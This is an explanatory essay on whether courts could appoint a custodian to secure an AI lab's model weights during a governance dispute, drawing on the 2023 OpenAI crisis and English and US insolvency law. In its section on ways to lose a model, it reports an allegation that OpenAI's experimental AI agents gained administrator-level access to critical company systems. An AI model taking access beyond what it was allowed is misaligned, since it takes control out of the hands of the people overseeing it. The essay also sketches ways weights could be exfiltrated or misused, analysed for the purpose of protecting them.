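# Could a court-appointed custodian safeguard an AI lab's model weights during a governance dispute?

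## What would a custodian of an AI lab hold, and why might one be wanted?

An AI lab is an organisation that trains large AI models and usually sells access to them. Two of the leading labs are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Both are controlled in unusual ways. A charity appoints OpenAI's directors, and a trust has the right to elect most of Anthropic's. In a governance dispute, people in or around a lab disagree about who may lawfully direct it. During the dispute, anyone with access to the models can do things that a later court judgment will not reverse.

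Company law already has an officer for such emergencies, the provisional liquidator. When someone petitions a court to wind up a company, meaning to close it and share out its assets, the court can appoint a provisional liquidator to protect those assets until it decides, normally without selling them. A court-appointed custodian would do something similar for an AI lab that is solvent and still trading.

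### Weights and compute

A large AI model consists mostly of numbers called weights. They start out more or less random, and training adjusts them a little at a time to improve the model's predictions on a huge amount of text. The finished weights are stored in ordinary files, which a computer needs to run the model. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Copies are exact, and copying leaves the original unchanged.

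Some developers publish their weights, so anyone can download them and run the model on their own machines, where the developer can't see how it is used. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models on guarded servers, and customers use those models over the internet. The law protects these weights largely as trade secrets, and that protection ends if they become public. Lawyers interviewed for Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* in October 2026 described AI companies suing competitors and former employees over trade secrets, partly because other intellectual property law gives AI little protection.

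Weights can't be used without compute, meaning the chips, data centres and cloud contracts that labs use to train and run models. Labs rent much of it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion, against $131 billion on hand. Microsoft was for years both OpenAI's main investor and its main compute provider. It invested $13.75 billion, and Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, note that a significant part of this came as purchases of cloud computing rather than cash.

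A custodian who took charge of "the model" would need more than one set of files. Bankruptcy lawyers have started to list what AI assets include because they expect to have to sell them. Lowenstein Sandler, a US law firm, lists trained models and their weights, stored datasets, the pipelines that turn raw data into training material, and the interfaces through which outside software reaches the system. Morgan Lewis (2026), another firm, adds that a company's own code and data may depend on licensed components and other people's infrastructure. A custodian would also need backups, older versions of the weights, encryption keys and administrator passwords. It may also be hard to identify the owner. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI names five OpenAI entities as defendants, and a court order over the weights would have to bind whichever of them owns or holds the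 files.

### Who controls a lab

On paper a board of directors runs the company. Who picks the directors differs from lab to lab.

Since October 2025, a charity called the OpenAI Foundation has controlled OpenAI's operating company, OpenAI Group. The Foundation appoints every director of the Group and can replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. It held only 26% of the shares when the restructuring closed, compared with roughly 27% for Microsoft and 47% for current and former employees and other investors. All but one of the Foundation's directors also sat on the Group's board at the start, so open conflict between the two boards looks unlikely while that overlap lasts. A dispute between the directors and the chief executive, or between the shareholders and the charity, is easier to imagine. Under agreements with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, the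 Foundation can also veto new model releases, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*.

Anthropic splits the power differently. In October 2026 the pseudonymous analyst loops counted seven board seats in *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026): two for the common shareholders, one for the preferred shareholders, and four for the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. One of the trust's seats was empty, so its appointees made up half of the sitting board, and the chief executive breaks ties. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for a planned public sale of shares, keeps the trust's right to elect a majority of the board. It also gives a company owned by the seven founders 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Strategic business partners mainly get stock without votes. On Mowshowitz's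 reading, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, so even formal control of Anthropic depends on which groups side with each other.

Engineers and cloud suppliers also have control that no charter mentions. Engineers know how the systems work, hold the passwords, and can leave. A cloud supplier owns the machines that store the weights and can stop the model by cutting off access to those machines, whatever the board decides.

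### Five days in November 2023

The OpenAI crisis of November 2023 is the standard example of a split between lawful and practical control. The charity's board was then "the overall governing body for all OpenAI activities" (OpenAI, 2023). On Friday 17 November its directors removed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They also removed Greg Brockman, the company's president, as chair of the board. Brockman had not been at the meeting, and he resigned the same day. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive, and two days later Emmett Shear, an outsider, replaced her.

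On the Monday, Microsoft announced that it was hiring Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI lab. Nearly all of OpenAI's staff signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board reinstated the two and resigned. Fan and Nguyen count nearly 670 signatories out of 700 staff, while Tech Brew (2023) reported 95% of roughly 770. Ilya Sutskever, who sat on the board that had fired Altman, also signed. The threat was credible because Microsoft had promised jobs at similar pay. The staff also had money at stake. TIME reported that Altman had been negotiating a sale of employee shares that valued OpenAI at more than $80 billion, and that the firing put the sale in doubt.

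Microsoft had no seat on the board and little formal say, but it could withhold the computing resources that OpenAI's products ran on, as Fortune (2023) pointed out at the time. Everyone knew it could do this, though it is less clear whether it ever threatened to. Late on Tuesday 21 November, OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new board. Of the four directors who had stayed on after the firing, only Adam D'Angelo kept a seat. Teodora Groza's *Musk v. Altman* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) attributes the reversal to pressure from Microsoft, but the effect of that pressure is hard to separate from that of the staff letter, since each strengthened the other.

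The directors had the authority to carry out the firing, so a lack of authority did not cause what followed. WilmerHale, a law firm that the new board's committee hired to investigate, concluded that the old board had acted within its broad discretion but had not foreseen that the firing would destabilise the company, according to findings OpenAI published. A review commissioned by the new board deserves some suspicion, but its conclusion about discretion favoured the old board.

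The episode is mixed evidence for a custodian. It lasted five days, two of them a weekend, so a court would have had little time to act. It also shows that a lab can come close to losing almost all its staff while its files stay untouched. But there is no public sign that anyone copied, deleted or released a model during those days. A custodian who had locked up the weights on the Friday would have prevented either side from doing so rashly, but would not have stopped the staff from leaving or Microsoft from hiring them. In the end the staff stayed. Altman wrote to the company afterwards that OpenAI had not lost a single employee or customer, though the same message welcomed back three researchers who had "rejoined".

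### Five ways to lose a model

The next dispute might go worse, and in more than one way.

Someone may copy the weights out of the lab. An engineer on the losing side could take them to a rival, or a director could keep a set as insurance. Copying would leave the lab's own files unchanged, and returning a drive would not prove that no other copies exist.

Someone may delete the model weights out of spite. A director or employee who believes a model is dangerous might also delete its weights because they think it is the responsible thing to do. If the backups are deleted too, the lab has to use the compute to train the model again.

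Public release of the weights is worse than a private copy because nobody can recall it. The released version may also be more dangerous than the one customers use. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November 2026, alleges that OpenAI builds safeguards into its released models but deliberately omits or removes them during training and experiments. If that is right, weights leaked from the research servers would lack those safeguards.

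A faction may also run or retrain the model without authority. It can do this without taking anything away, as long as it keeps its logins. For example, it could use the model to write code for a competing venture, or train it further to behave as the faction prefers.

Last, the model may lose value or become less secure during the dispute. The weights don't change, but rivals release better models, the people who understand the system leave, cloud bills go unpaid, and nobody fixes newly discovered vulnerabilities. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI's own experimental AI agents gained administrator-level access to critical company systems. OpenAI was fully staffed at the time, and a lab that had lost much of its staff would be an easier target.

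These cases involve two wrongs, misuse and dissipation. Misuse means running, changing, copying or releasing a model without authority from whoever lawfully controls it. Dissipation means any loss of assets, by transfer, concealment, destruction or neglect, that would defeat the court's final decision. The two often overlap, but either can happen alone.

| Harm | Misuse? | Dissipation? | What the eventual winner gets |
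|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the weights out | Yes | Yes, if a rival gains the secret | The same files, no longer exclusive |
| Deleting them | No, unless it is part of altering the model | Yes | Nothing, or an old backup |
| Releasing them | Yes | Yes | Files that anyone can have free |
| Running or retraining without authority | Yes | Only if it overwrites the original or drains the lab's resources | Often the same files, intact |
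| Decay of value or security | No | Yes, by neglect | The same files, worth less or easier to steal |

The fourth row poses a problem for anyone adapting the role of custodian from company law. Suppose a faction uses a model for a week to break into other people's computers and then logs off. The model is still intact, so a custodian watching only for missing property would have nothing to report, and the victims are outsiders with no part in the lawsuit. Guarding against dissipation protects the eventual winner of the case, but protecting everyone else also means guarding against misuse, which requires monitoring what the machines are doing as well as where the files are.

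### The proposal, and whether any court has tried it

Under the proposal, a court would appoint an outside custodian during a governance dispute to take control of a lab's weights and the means of using them, so that no faction can act on them until someone has settled who is in charge. The custodian would have no authority to exploit what they hold, whether by selling, licensing or publishing the weights, or by training or running the model for their own purposes.

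These two conditions can fail separately. If an engineer still has a copy at home, the faction can act even if the custodian behaves perfectly. If the custodian has the only working access, the law forbids them to exploit it, but they are still physically able to.

As of early December 2026, there is no public sign that any court has appointed a custodian or receiver over a frontier lab, meaning one that builds the most capable models. A receiver is the more familiar officer, whom courts appoint to hold or manage disputed property for all sides. The nearest cases seek other remedies. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that Florida's attorney general asked a state court in September to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent guardrails. California's suit seeks an injunction, penalties and "other equitable relief", which could cover many things, but the suit's title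 mentions no custodian. Anthropic has told California's governor that the state should be able to ask a court to block models that pose a serious risk, according to *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky* (Stanciuc, 2026). Elon Musk asked a court to remove Altman and undo OpenAI's restructuring, but he lost in May 2026 when a jury found that he had sued too late (The Sacramento Bee, 2026).

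An order to stop building or releasing a model leaves the weights with the people who already have them and relies on them to obey. That may be enough when a state is suing a company whose management is united and has a business to protect. But in a governance dispute, the court may not know which managers speak for the company, and the person most tempted to copy the weights may be someone who expects to lose their job soon.

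## What may a provisional liquidator do, and when does preserving allow selling?

English company law deals with that difficulty by transferring control from every faction to one outsider, the provisional liquidator. Provisional liquidators can run the business, cancel its contracts, seize its computers and dismiss its staff. Their appointment often causes the business to fail. They usually can't sell its assets. The Insolvency Service's *Content of order, duties and functions of provisional liquidator* (2011), part of a manual for the officials who often do the job, has a paragraph headed "No duty or power to realise property", where "realise" means turn into money. But in February 2026 an English judge held that two provisional liquidators had stayed within their powers when they sold most of a company without asking the court.

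The Insolvency Service, a UK government agency, replaced the manual in March 2021 with its *Technical guidance for official receivers* (2021), so the manual is better evidence of how the work is done in practice than of the current rules.

### From petition to appointment

A court can appoint a provisional liquidator only after someone has petitioned to wind up the company. The usual ground for a petition is that the company cannot pay its debts. A petitioner can also argue that winding up would be "just and equitable", even if the company is solvent. The Secretary of State, a government minister, can petition in the public interest.

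Under *The Insolvency (England and Wales) Rules 2016*, the petitioner, any creditor, any contributory (usually a shareholder), the company itself or the Secretary of State may then apply for a provisional liquidator. The applicant files a witness statement with the grounds and an estimate of the assets' value, and informs the official receiver, a civil servant attached to the court. The court can appoint the official receiver or a licensed insolvency practitioner. Most practitioners are accountants, and few would know how to secure a cluster of AI chips. But the court may also appoint a special manager to run the business under the liquidator's supervision, according to the Insolvency Service's *Action following appointment of official receiver as provisional liquidator* (2011).

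Normally the company hears of the application and can contest it. The Insolvency Service (2011) noted that the company often then offers to change its practices. The court may then not need to appoint anyone. Applying without warning the company requires exceptional circumstances. According to the New Law Journal's account of Winnington Networks, a 2014 case, a judge should hear such an application only if a warning would let the company defeat the purpose of the order, or if there was literally no time to give one. Warning an AI lab could easily let it defeat that purpose, because someone who learned on Friday of a Monday hearing could copy the weights over the weekend.

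The judge first asks whether the petitioner is likely to get a winding-up order eventually, and a good case on first impression isn't enough. The Court of Appeal settled on this test in the case summarised in Maitland Chambers' *Revenue & Customs Commissioners v Rochdale Drinks Distributors Ltd (2011)*. The test is awkward for people fighting over a lab, who mostly want to run the company rather than close it.

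Even if a winding-up order is likely, the judge must decide whether an appointment is justified, which depends mainly on whether the assets are at risk. Maitland Chambers' *In the Matter of Sed Essex Ltd (2013)* gives other factors a judge may consider. Someone may be about to destroy the company's records, or the managers may need to be investigated urgently. The company may also be unable to trade anyway, because transfers of its property after a petition are void if a winding-up order follows, unless the court approves them. More generally, the judge looks for the course that does the least irreparable harm to either side. Publishing a lab's weights causes irreparable harm, and shutting the lab down may too.

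The judges in *Revenue and Customs v Rochdale Drinks Distributors Ltd* also compared appointing a provisional liquidator with a freezing order, a court order that forbids someone to move assets. A freezing order leaves room for ordinary trading, at least in theory, but with a provisional liquidator "the business will usually grind to an instant halt". They added that the need to save a company's records can justify the appointment even without fraud, and in that case there was "almost irrefutable evidence of chaos".

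### One day in March 2026

The High Court of Justice's *London Bridging Limited (In Administration), Re* (2026) shows how quickly this can happen. Market Financial Solutions (MFS) arranged short-term loans against property. Investors had put in about £400 million through a special-purpose company (the issuer), which passed the money to London Bridging, an MFS affiliate, to lend. London Bridging held accounts on trust for the issuer, so borrowers' repayments should have gone into one of those accounts and then to the investors.

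By early March 2026 both MFS and London Bridging were in administration, a procedure in which insolvency practitioners run a company in place of its directors. London Bridging's administrators learned that a small company called Twinwin had been an intermediary between London Bridging and some of the borrowers. Records showed that London Bridging had paid Twinwin £3,234,106 in July 2025. Twinwin had apparently lent the money on at 1.05% a month, although London Bridging's paperwork showed a loan direct to the borrowers at 0.7%. In January 2026 Twinwin received £608,786 when a borrower repaid part of the loan, and none of it reached the trust account.

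London Bridging and the issuer filed their application on Thursday 5 March, and Judge Burton heard it the next day. She excluded the press and sat in private, and Twinwin knew nothing about the hearing. Twinwin's only director, who was also a director of at least 103 other companies, had recently been in touch with London Bridging's administrators, but the applicants feared that if they told him, people would be tipped off and the money would disappear.

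Judge Burton called the power "draconian" and said a court should consider other ways of getting the same result. Applying the test, she found that the applicants had a good arguable case that Twinwin owed them money, because it seemed to have received trust funds improperly and to have helped others break the trust. They were likely to get a winding-up order on the just and equitable ground. (Creditors seldom petition on that ground alone, though an English court confirmed in 1996 that they can.) There was a serious risk of dissipation, since money had already gone astray and the owner of the MFS group had left for Dubai, apparently unexpectedly. No other suitable way of securing the assets was immediately available.

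Three weeks earlier, another judge had tried a milder measure at London Bridging, putting receivers in charge of its collection account and loan records and giving the company three days from service of the order to hand over information about the loans. The company did not do so, and according to the evidence Judge Burton saw, the receivers got no meaningful cooperation. Placing a few named files under a court officer may likewise fail to protect model weights if the old management keeps the passwords.

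She appointed provisional liquidators the same day, with only the powers set out in the order. Twinwin would get a hearing at a later date, and either side could return to court before then. All of her findings rested on one side's evidence because the other side wasn't there.

The OpenAI crisis of 2023 lasted five days, so an English court could in principle have acted before it ended. But the applicants in Twinwin had their evidence ready. The issuer had been asking questions about the loans since December, and the administrators had already spoken to a solicitor who had acted for Twinwin. Lab employees surprised by their chief executive's departure would have no comparable evidence to show a judge.

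### Who pays if the appointment was a mistake

The issuer in Twinwin also promised to compensate the company if the appointment turned out to be wrong. Courts generally require this promise, which is called a cross-undertaking in damages. The judge expected the issuer to have at least £50 million of secured assets to cover any compensation.

The Court of Appeal's *The Commissioners For HMRC v Payroll & Pension Services* (2024) explains why courts insist on a cross-undertaking. HMRC, the British tax authority, petitioned in November 2023 to wind up a payroll company that it said owed £7.39 million. A judge agreed to appoint provisional liquidators on condition that HMRC gave an unlimited cross-undertaking. In July 2024, after the provisional liquidators had been appointed, a different judge dismissed the petition. He thought the company had been involved in a fraud of some sort, but he found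 a genuine dispute over whether it owed HMRC the money at all.

HMRC nonetheless argued on appeal that it should not have had to give the promise because it was acting for the public, but the Court of Appeal disagreed. Lord Justice Lewison wrote that an injunction is meant to keep things as they are while the parties litigate, whereas appointing a provisional liquidator is almost always "the instant death of a trading company". Courts excuse public bodies from giving the promise when they are enforcing the law to protect the public, but HMRC had come to court as a creditor, with the same remedies as any other creditor.

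HMRC also asked for a cap on its liability, and suggested the value of the company plus the liquidators' costs. Lewison replied that in most cases this was probably the size of the loss anyway. For a leading AI lab, that sum could be enormous. OpenAI was valued at more than $80 billion in 2023, which no dismissed director could cover, though a rich investor such as Microsoft or a government perhaps could. English courts sometimes accept a capped promise from someone with no personal interest in the outcome, such as a liquidator acting for creditors, and a charity's trustees might ask for similar treatment. Without such a concession, this remedy would be available mainly to the richest party in the dispute.

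### What the order changes

Parliament left a provisional liquidator's powers almost entirely to the court. Under section 135 of the Insolvency Act 1986, the person appointed "shall carry out such functions as the court may confer on him", and "his powers may be limited by the order appointing him", so the job can differ considerably from one case to another.

The petitioner usually drafts the order, often from a standard form, and the judge decides whether to accept it. This is fairly harmless when the petitioner is an unpaid supplier. In a governance dispute, however, one faction would write the first draft of the custodian's powers, and the other faction might not know about the hearing.

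Once the order takes effect, the directors lose control of the company. Building's *A quick guide on the corporate insolvency procedure of provisional liquidation* notes that they keep a residual power to oppose the winding-up petition, which the Insolvency Service says includes hiring lawyers. An evenly split board may be unable to agree to use this power. The company's existing solicitors and accountants lose their authority to act for it as soon as they hear of the appointment. Creditors can't start or continue lawsuits against the company without the court's permission, which stops the quickest of them from taking everything.

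Directors and staff, including those who left within the past year, must give the liquidator the information he or she reasonably needs. A director can't refuse on the ground that the answer might be incriminating. Although it relies on people telling the truth, this duty could be the most useful part of the liquidator's role at a lab, because safeguarding the weights depends so much on knowing who has the passwords and where the backups are.

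On the first day, according to the 2011 manual, officials collect the order from the court and call the company's bank to freeze its accounts, asking the bank not to warn anyone. If the company has several sites, a team enters each of them at the same time. They find the directors, change the locks if necessary, list the equipment and send the staff home until someone decides whether the business will carry on. Officials are to keep it going only if that will benefit the creditors and the company, and someone has guaranteed the officials against losses. Before letting anyone use the computers, they arrange for the records on them to be copied exactly ("imaged").

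That last step is sensible for accounts but would be risky for model weights, because an investigator's image of a research server might contain the whole model and so create another copy to guard.

A provisional liquidator who seizes someone else's property by mistake is not liable if the mistake was honest and not negligent. According to the Insolvency Service, though, this protection covers only tangible property. It would cover a hard drive but might not cover the model weights stored on it, so a custodian who took weights belonging to another company in the same group might be liable.

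The appointment normally lasts until the court decides the petition. The court can end it sooner at the request of the provisional liquidator or anyone who was entitled to apply for the appointment, and it can remove an insolvency practitioner who fails to provide the financial security that the law requires. If the court makes a winding-up order, the provisional liquidator automatically leaves office and a liquidator collects and shares out the assets. If the court dismisses the petition, the directors regain control of the company, but what the provisional liquidator did in the meantime remains valid. The court sets the provisional liquidator's pay, considering the hours worked, the complexity of the case, the value of the property and how well the person did the job. Unless the judge decides otherwise, this money comes out of the company's property even if the petition fails. A lab that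 wins its case would therefore have to pay for the custodian and then recover the money from whoever gave the cross-undertaking.

### Nine days at Versilia

Versilia Solutions, a company based in Northampton, ran the service airline passengers use to buy things on board. By September 2025 it owed Avianca and four related airlines US$765,307, and they petitioned to wind it up. It resisted until late November, when its directors asked the court to put the company into administration, with a sale of its best assets to a connected buyer already arranged. The airlines instead asked the court to appoint provisional liquidators. On the evening before the hearing, the directors' solicitors wrote that the company had "effectively ceased trading" after losing its main contracts.

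On 10 December 2025 Judge Klein appointed two insolvency practitioners, Michael Leeds and Kristina Kicks. The High Court's judgment in *Aerovías Del Continente Americano SA Avianca & Ors v Versilia Solutions Limited* (2026) reproduces the order, whose terms the judge there described as fairly standard. Paragraph 6 of the order sets out functions and powers, and paragraph 7 adds further powers.

| Paragraph | What the liquidators could do | Limit |
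|---|---|---|
| 6(a) | Find and take possession of all the company's property, at home or abroad, even if someone else has it | No distributing it or parting with it until further order, "except pursuant to the functions hereby conferred" |
| 6(b), 6(c) | Enter the company's premises and collect its books and records | None stated |
| 6(d), 6(e) | Investigate its affairs and past transactions | As far as necessary to protect or trace assets |
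| 6(f), 6(h) | Do anything "necessary or expedient" to protect the property, and anything incidental to their functions | Protection of the assets |
| 6(g), 7(g), 7(h) | Bring, defend and settle lawsuits | For 6(g), only in order to carry out the functions above |
| 7(a) | Seize computers, servers and storage devices | The company must own or use them, or have done so |
| 7(b) | Carry on the business | As far as they think fit to preserve the assets until the hearing |
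| 7(c) | Complete or terminate contracts | None stated |
| 7(d) | Sell or otherwise deal with assets | "In the ordinary course of business" |
| 7(j) | Pay staff, or dismiss them | Dismissal only if there is no money to pay them |
| 7(k), 7(l) | Obtain bank statements and operate the accounts | None stated |

The provisional liquidators could also hire lawyers and other advisers, negotiate with creditors, and use the statutory powers to question people. Paragraph 8 exempted their transfers from the rule that voids transfers made after a petition.

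Much of this would suit a custodian of an AI lab. Paragraph 7(a) covers machines that the company merely uses, so its wording would cover rented servers, though a judge might hesitate to let anyone remove them from a cloud supplier's data centre. The power to carry on the business is more troubling, because a lab's ordinary business is selling access to its models. A custodian appointed under a standard order could therefore run the models for customers every day and describe that as preservation.

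Versilia soon had little business to carry on. The day after the appointment, a company called Altura offered £70,000 for parts of the business and certain assets, and wanted an answer by 16 December. On the 12th the liquidators learned that Volotea, one of the main customers, was ending its contract. On the 15th Versilia's managers asked urgently for $41,000 for its Chilean subsidiary, because a caterer there was threatening to stop work. The next day Volotea offered €30,000 for the payment terminals that Versilia had been using under the two companies' contract.

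The liquidators asked a valuation firm, Gordon Brothers, for advice. The practitioners who had been preparing for the administration had already looked for buyers and received 11 offers. The best was also for £70,000, but that buyer wanted the money customers owed the company as well, and Altura did not. Gordon Brothers thought further marketing would cost money while the business kept declining. Selling to Altura would also transfer most of the British staff to the buyer, leaving fewer claims against the company. The firm recommended accepting Altura's offer, and the liquidators sold on 19 December, nine days after their appointment. They heard the same day that another customer was leaving.

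They had not asked the court beforehand. At the end of January they applied for retrospective approval, and Lance Ashworth KC, sitting as a deputy High Court judge, heard the application in February.

He held that they did not need it, because the order already covered the sale. He reasoned that turning the offer down would not have protected the assets, which would have lost value. He also thought that they had not "parted with" anything under paragraph 6(a), since they had turned the assets into cash and still held the cash. If that was wrong, the exception at the end of 6(a) let them part with property in carrying out their other functions, which included protecting the company's property. He gave no weight to the power of sale in paragraph 7(d), because selling most of a business is not in the ordinary course of business.

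The point about cash is hard to accept as a reading of the words. The business had passed from Versilia to Altura, and most people would call that parting with it. The argument from the exception is better. It also helped that nobody opposed the application. The airlines had no objection, and the judge understood that the buyers were the company's directors or people connected to them. Versilia was insolvent, and its directors admitted the debt and had no realistic chance of getting the company back. Another High Court judge, faced with a shareholder who objected, would be free to decide differently.

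Even so, the judge thought that the liquidators should have asked first. They had permission to return to court at any time, and he had no doubt that the court would have heard them "in very short order". He found no proper explanation for why they had not applied. He also mildly criticised the airlines' lawyers, who knew on 10 December that a sale was likely and could have asked for an express power to sell. He warned that his decision was not "carte blanche" and said he expected provisional liquidators in the same position to apply in advance.

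The complaint was fair, because eight days passed between the offer and the sale, and in Twinwin the court took only one day to go from application to appointment.

The judge added that he could have approved the sale afterwards even if the order had not covered it. The Court of Appeal had said in 1997 that a court can confirm what a receiver did without authority, and he considered a provisional liquidator's position similar. The test would be whether the court would have approved the sale if the liquidators had asked beforehand. Late approval is tolerable when the worst outcome is a bad price for some payment terminals. But if a custodian has already handed over model weights, a judge who disapproves can award damages but can't undo the disclosure.

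### When selling counts as protecting

In Ashborder v Green Gas Power, an English case from 2005 that at first looks like the opposite of Versilia, Mr Justice Etherton stopped provisional liquidators from using a power to sell that the order expressly gave them. He pointed out that they are not ordinary liquidators "seeking to realise the assets of the company for the best value". They wanted to sell the companies' legal claims to the creditor who had brought the petition, and the companies needed those claims to defeat it.

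The liquidators in Ashborder lost even though the wording of their powers covered the sale, while those in Versilia won without an express power that fitted. The cases differ in how the sale would affect the dispute. Selling the claims in Ashborder would have given the petitioner its victory before the hearing, whereas selling Versilia's business affected nothing still in dispute.

In Union Accident Insurance (1972), the court ordered the provisional liquidator to take possession of the insurer's assets, collect them and protect them, without parting with them. Mr Justice Plowman held that this did not necessarily mean keeping every office open, because protecting a company's assets also involves reducing what it owes. A custodian could make the same argument for switching off an expensive training run.

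In Australia the power of sale comes from statute. Section 472 of the *Corporations Act 2001* gives provisional liquidators their functions and powers directly, whereas the English Act leaves them to the judge. According to Allens' *A drastic intrusion appointing provisional liquidators to a solvent company* (2025), they may carry on the company's business and have most of a full liquidator's powers. Judges can also set out the powers expressly, as the Federal Court of Australia (2024) did when it appointed a provisional liquidator to MLPG Holdings with all the powers of a liquidator.

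A provisional liquidator in Australia may not use its powers freely. The leading case is Codisco, decided in New South Wales in 1974 and quoted at length in Versilia. Chief Judge Bowen said that a provisional liquidator's task is generally "to preserve the existing position, to maintain the status quo", and that anyone who uses the powers for other purposes risks the court's disapproval. But if a quick sale is the only way to save the assets, or at least their value for creditors and shareholders, the liquidator may sell subject to the court's approval. A creditor or shareholder can challenge the sale. Bowen approved the sale in Codisco after considering what the creditors wanted. In a later case, Bayswood, the alternative to a sale was to close the business almost at once.

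The two countries start from different texts but reach much the same rule. A provisional liquidator may sell if waiting would destroy the value, but ought to let a judge review the sale first. That review can take weeks. In the Supreme Court of Bermuda's *In the Matter of US Holdings Limited* (2024), a case about the power to sell and the duty to preserve assets until a winding-up order, provisional liquidators sought the court's blessing for a "momentous decision". The judge first heard them on 12 February and ruled seven weeks later, on 2 April.

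A custodian of an AI lab could try to use the Versilia argument, since a model loses value as rivals release better ones. I don't expect it to get far in a governance dispute. Versilia's creditors wanted to be paid, so £70,000 in a bank account suited them better than tills and failing contracts. For a charity that controls a lab in order to decide how its models are used, money is no substitute for the model. Its position is much closer to Ashborder, because a sale even at an excellent price would take away what the charity went to court about and give it to a buyer who was not a party to the case.

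The standard wording would also need to change. Paragraph 6(a) forbids the liquidators to part with the company's property, which is enough to protect a lorry or a payment terminal. But someone who gives away a copy of the weights still has the weights, and could argue that they have parted with nothing. An order for a lab would have to forbid copying and disclosure explicitly.

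## Could a court appoint such a custodian over a solvent AI lab?

A court probably could, though not in every dispute that people worry about. An English court can appoint a provisional liquidator only if someone has petitioned to close the company, and most people fighting over a lab want it to survive. American courts can put an outsider in charge of a company that will carry on, but the usual grounds are deadlock, unpaid debts or proven misconduct. OpenAI's board was not deadlocked in November 2023, and the company was paying its bills.

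### Petitioning to close a company you want to keep

A dismissed chief executive who hopes to return, or a charity that wants to keep control of its models, would have to petition to end the company by winding it up before an English judge would appoint a provisional liquidator. Either could withdraw the petition later, but customers and staff might leave as soon as they heard of it. A judge who suspects that the petitioner doesn't really want a winding up can also dismiss the petition as an abuse of process.

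For a solvent lab, the petitioner would rely on the "just and equitable" ground in section 122 of the Insolvency Act 1986. Judges have never set a fixed list of qualifying situations, but some old cases closely resemble a governance dispute at a lab.

In 1916 the Court of Appeal wound up Yenidje Tobacco, a profitable cigarette maker. Its two owners had equal shares and votes, and they had stopped speaking, so the company secretary carried messages between them. The judges treated the business as a partnership that had broken down. The same reasoning might apply to a lab with an evenly split board and no way to break ties.

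German Date Coffee, decided in 1882, is closer to an argument about a lab's mission. The founders set up the company to buy a German patent for making a coffee substitute from dates, but the German authorities refused the patent. The company was solvent and making the product anyway, and most shareholders wanted to continue, but the court wound it up because the purpose for which people had invested was gone. A charity could make a similar argument about a lab that it founded to develop AI safely. But modern English companies can usually pursue any lawful business, so the charity would need something in the lab's constitution that confined the lab to that purpose.

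The case most like the firing of Altman is Ebrahimi v Westbourne Galleries, a 1972 House of Lords decision. Ebrahimi and Nazar ran a carpet business as equals. Nazar's son joined them, and father and son later used their combined votes to remove Ebrahimi as a director. They had the legal power to do this, but the Lords wound the company up because Ebrahimi and Nazar had gone into business on the understanding that both would help manage it. Judges apply this reasoning to small firms built on personal trust, so it would be hard to extend to a lab with outside investors and thousands of staff.

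The court can also refuse a winding-up order if the shareholder petitioning for it has another remedy and is being unreasonable in not using it. Shareholders usually do have another remedy, a claim for unfair prejudice under the Companies Act 2006, which often ends with one side buying the other's shares. While that claim is pending, the court can appoint a receiver under the Senior Courts Act 1981 wherever it considers this "just and convenient", without a winding-up petition. This would be the more sensible route for a solvent English lab, though the receivers at London Bridging got little from it because the old management would not cooperate.

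### An English order over an American lab

Google DeepMind, the best-known lab registered in England, has a single owner, so a fight over who controls it is less likely. OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies with offices in London. English courts can wind up a foreign company, but only if it has a sufficient connection with England, there is a reasonable possibility that the order would benefit the people asking for it, and the court has jurisdiction over at least one person with an interest in the company's assets.

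A London office and British staff might satisfy the first condition, but an English judge would probably tell the parties to litigate control of a Delaware company in Delaware. In a 1991 case about Harrods (Buenos Aires), the Court of Appeal sent a minority shareholder to the Argentine courts, even though the company was registered in England, because its business and management were in Argentina.

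The order would then have to take effect in the United States, where most of the servers are. That step can fail, as it did for Global Cord Blood, a company registered in the Cayman Islands that stored umbilical cord blood in China. In September 2022 a Cayman court appointed provisional liquidators at the request of a shareholder, who was challenging a large acquisition and wanted to know what had happened to the company's cash. The liquidators asked a New York bankruptcy court to recognise the Cayman case so that they could use American court powers. The judge refused in December because American law provides this recognition for proceedings that deal with a company's debts on behalf of its creditors generally, and he thought the Cayman case was mainly about corporate governance and suspected fraud. An American court could refuse provisional liquidators appointed in London over a solvent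 lab for the same reason.

### The American remedies

OpenAI Group, its controlling charity and Anthropic are all Delaware corporations headquartered in San Francisco. Delaware law normally governs disputes among a Delaware company's directors and shareholders, and the state's Court of Chancery, which has no juries, hears many of them. California courts have power over people and property in California, and California's attorney general supervises charitable assets there. Federal courts handle bankruptcy.

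| Remedy | Who may ask | What they must show | May the appointee run the business? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delaware custodian | Any stockholder | A deadlock among stockholders or directors, or an abandoned business | Yes, unless the court limits the role |
| Status quo order | A party to a lawsuit over who holds office | A threat of irreparable harm, a reasonable case, and more harm without the order than with it | Nobody is appointed, and the managers in place carry on |
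| Receiver pending judgment | A party to a lawsuit, usually one with a probable interest in the property | A danger to the property that milder orders can't meet | If the order gives that power |
| Interim bankruptcy trustee | A creditor or other interested party, once creditors have filed to force the company into bankruptcy | A need to preserve the company's property or prevent loss | Yes |
| Receiver or monitor over a charity | Usually the state attorney general | Serious misconduct or misuse of charitable assets | A receiver may; a monitor only watches and reports |

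### The Delaware custodian

The closest match to the proposal is the custodian that a court can appoint under section 226 of Delaware's General Corporation Law, even when the company is solvent. The custodian has the powers of a receiver, including taking charge of the company's assets and affairs, but the role is normally "to continue the business of the corporation and not to liquidate its affairs". A judge could therefore order a custodian to take control of a lab's weights, passwords and cloud accounts while the company kept operating.

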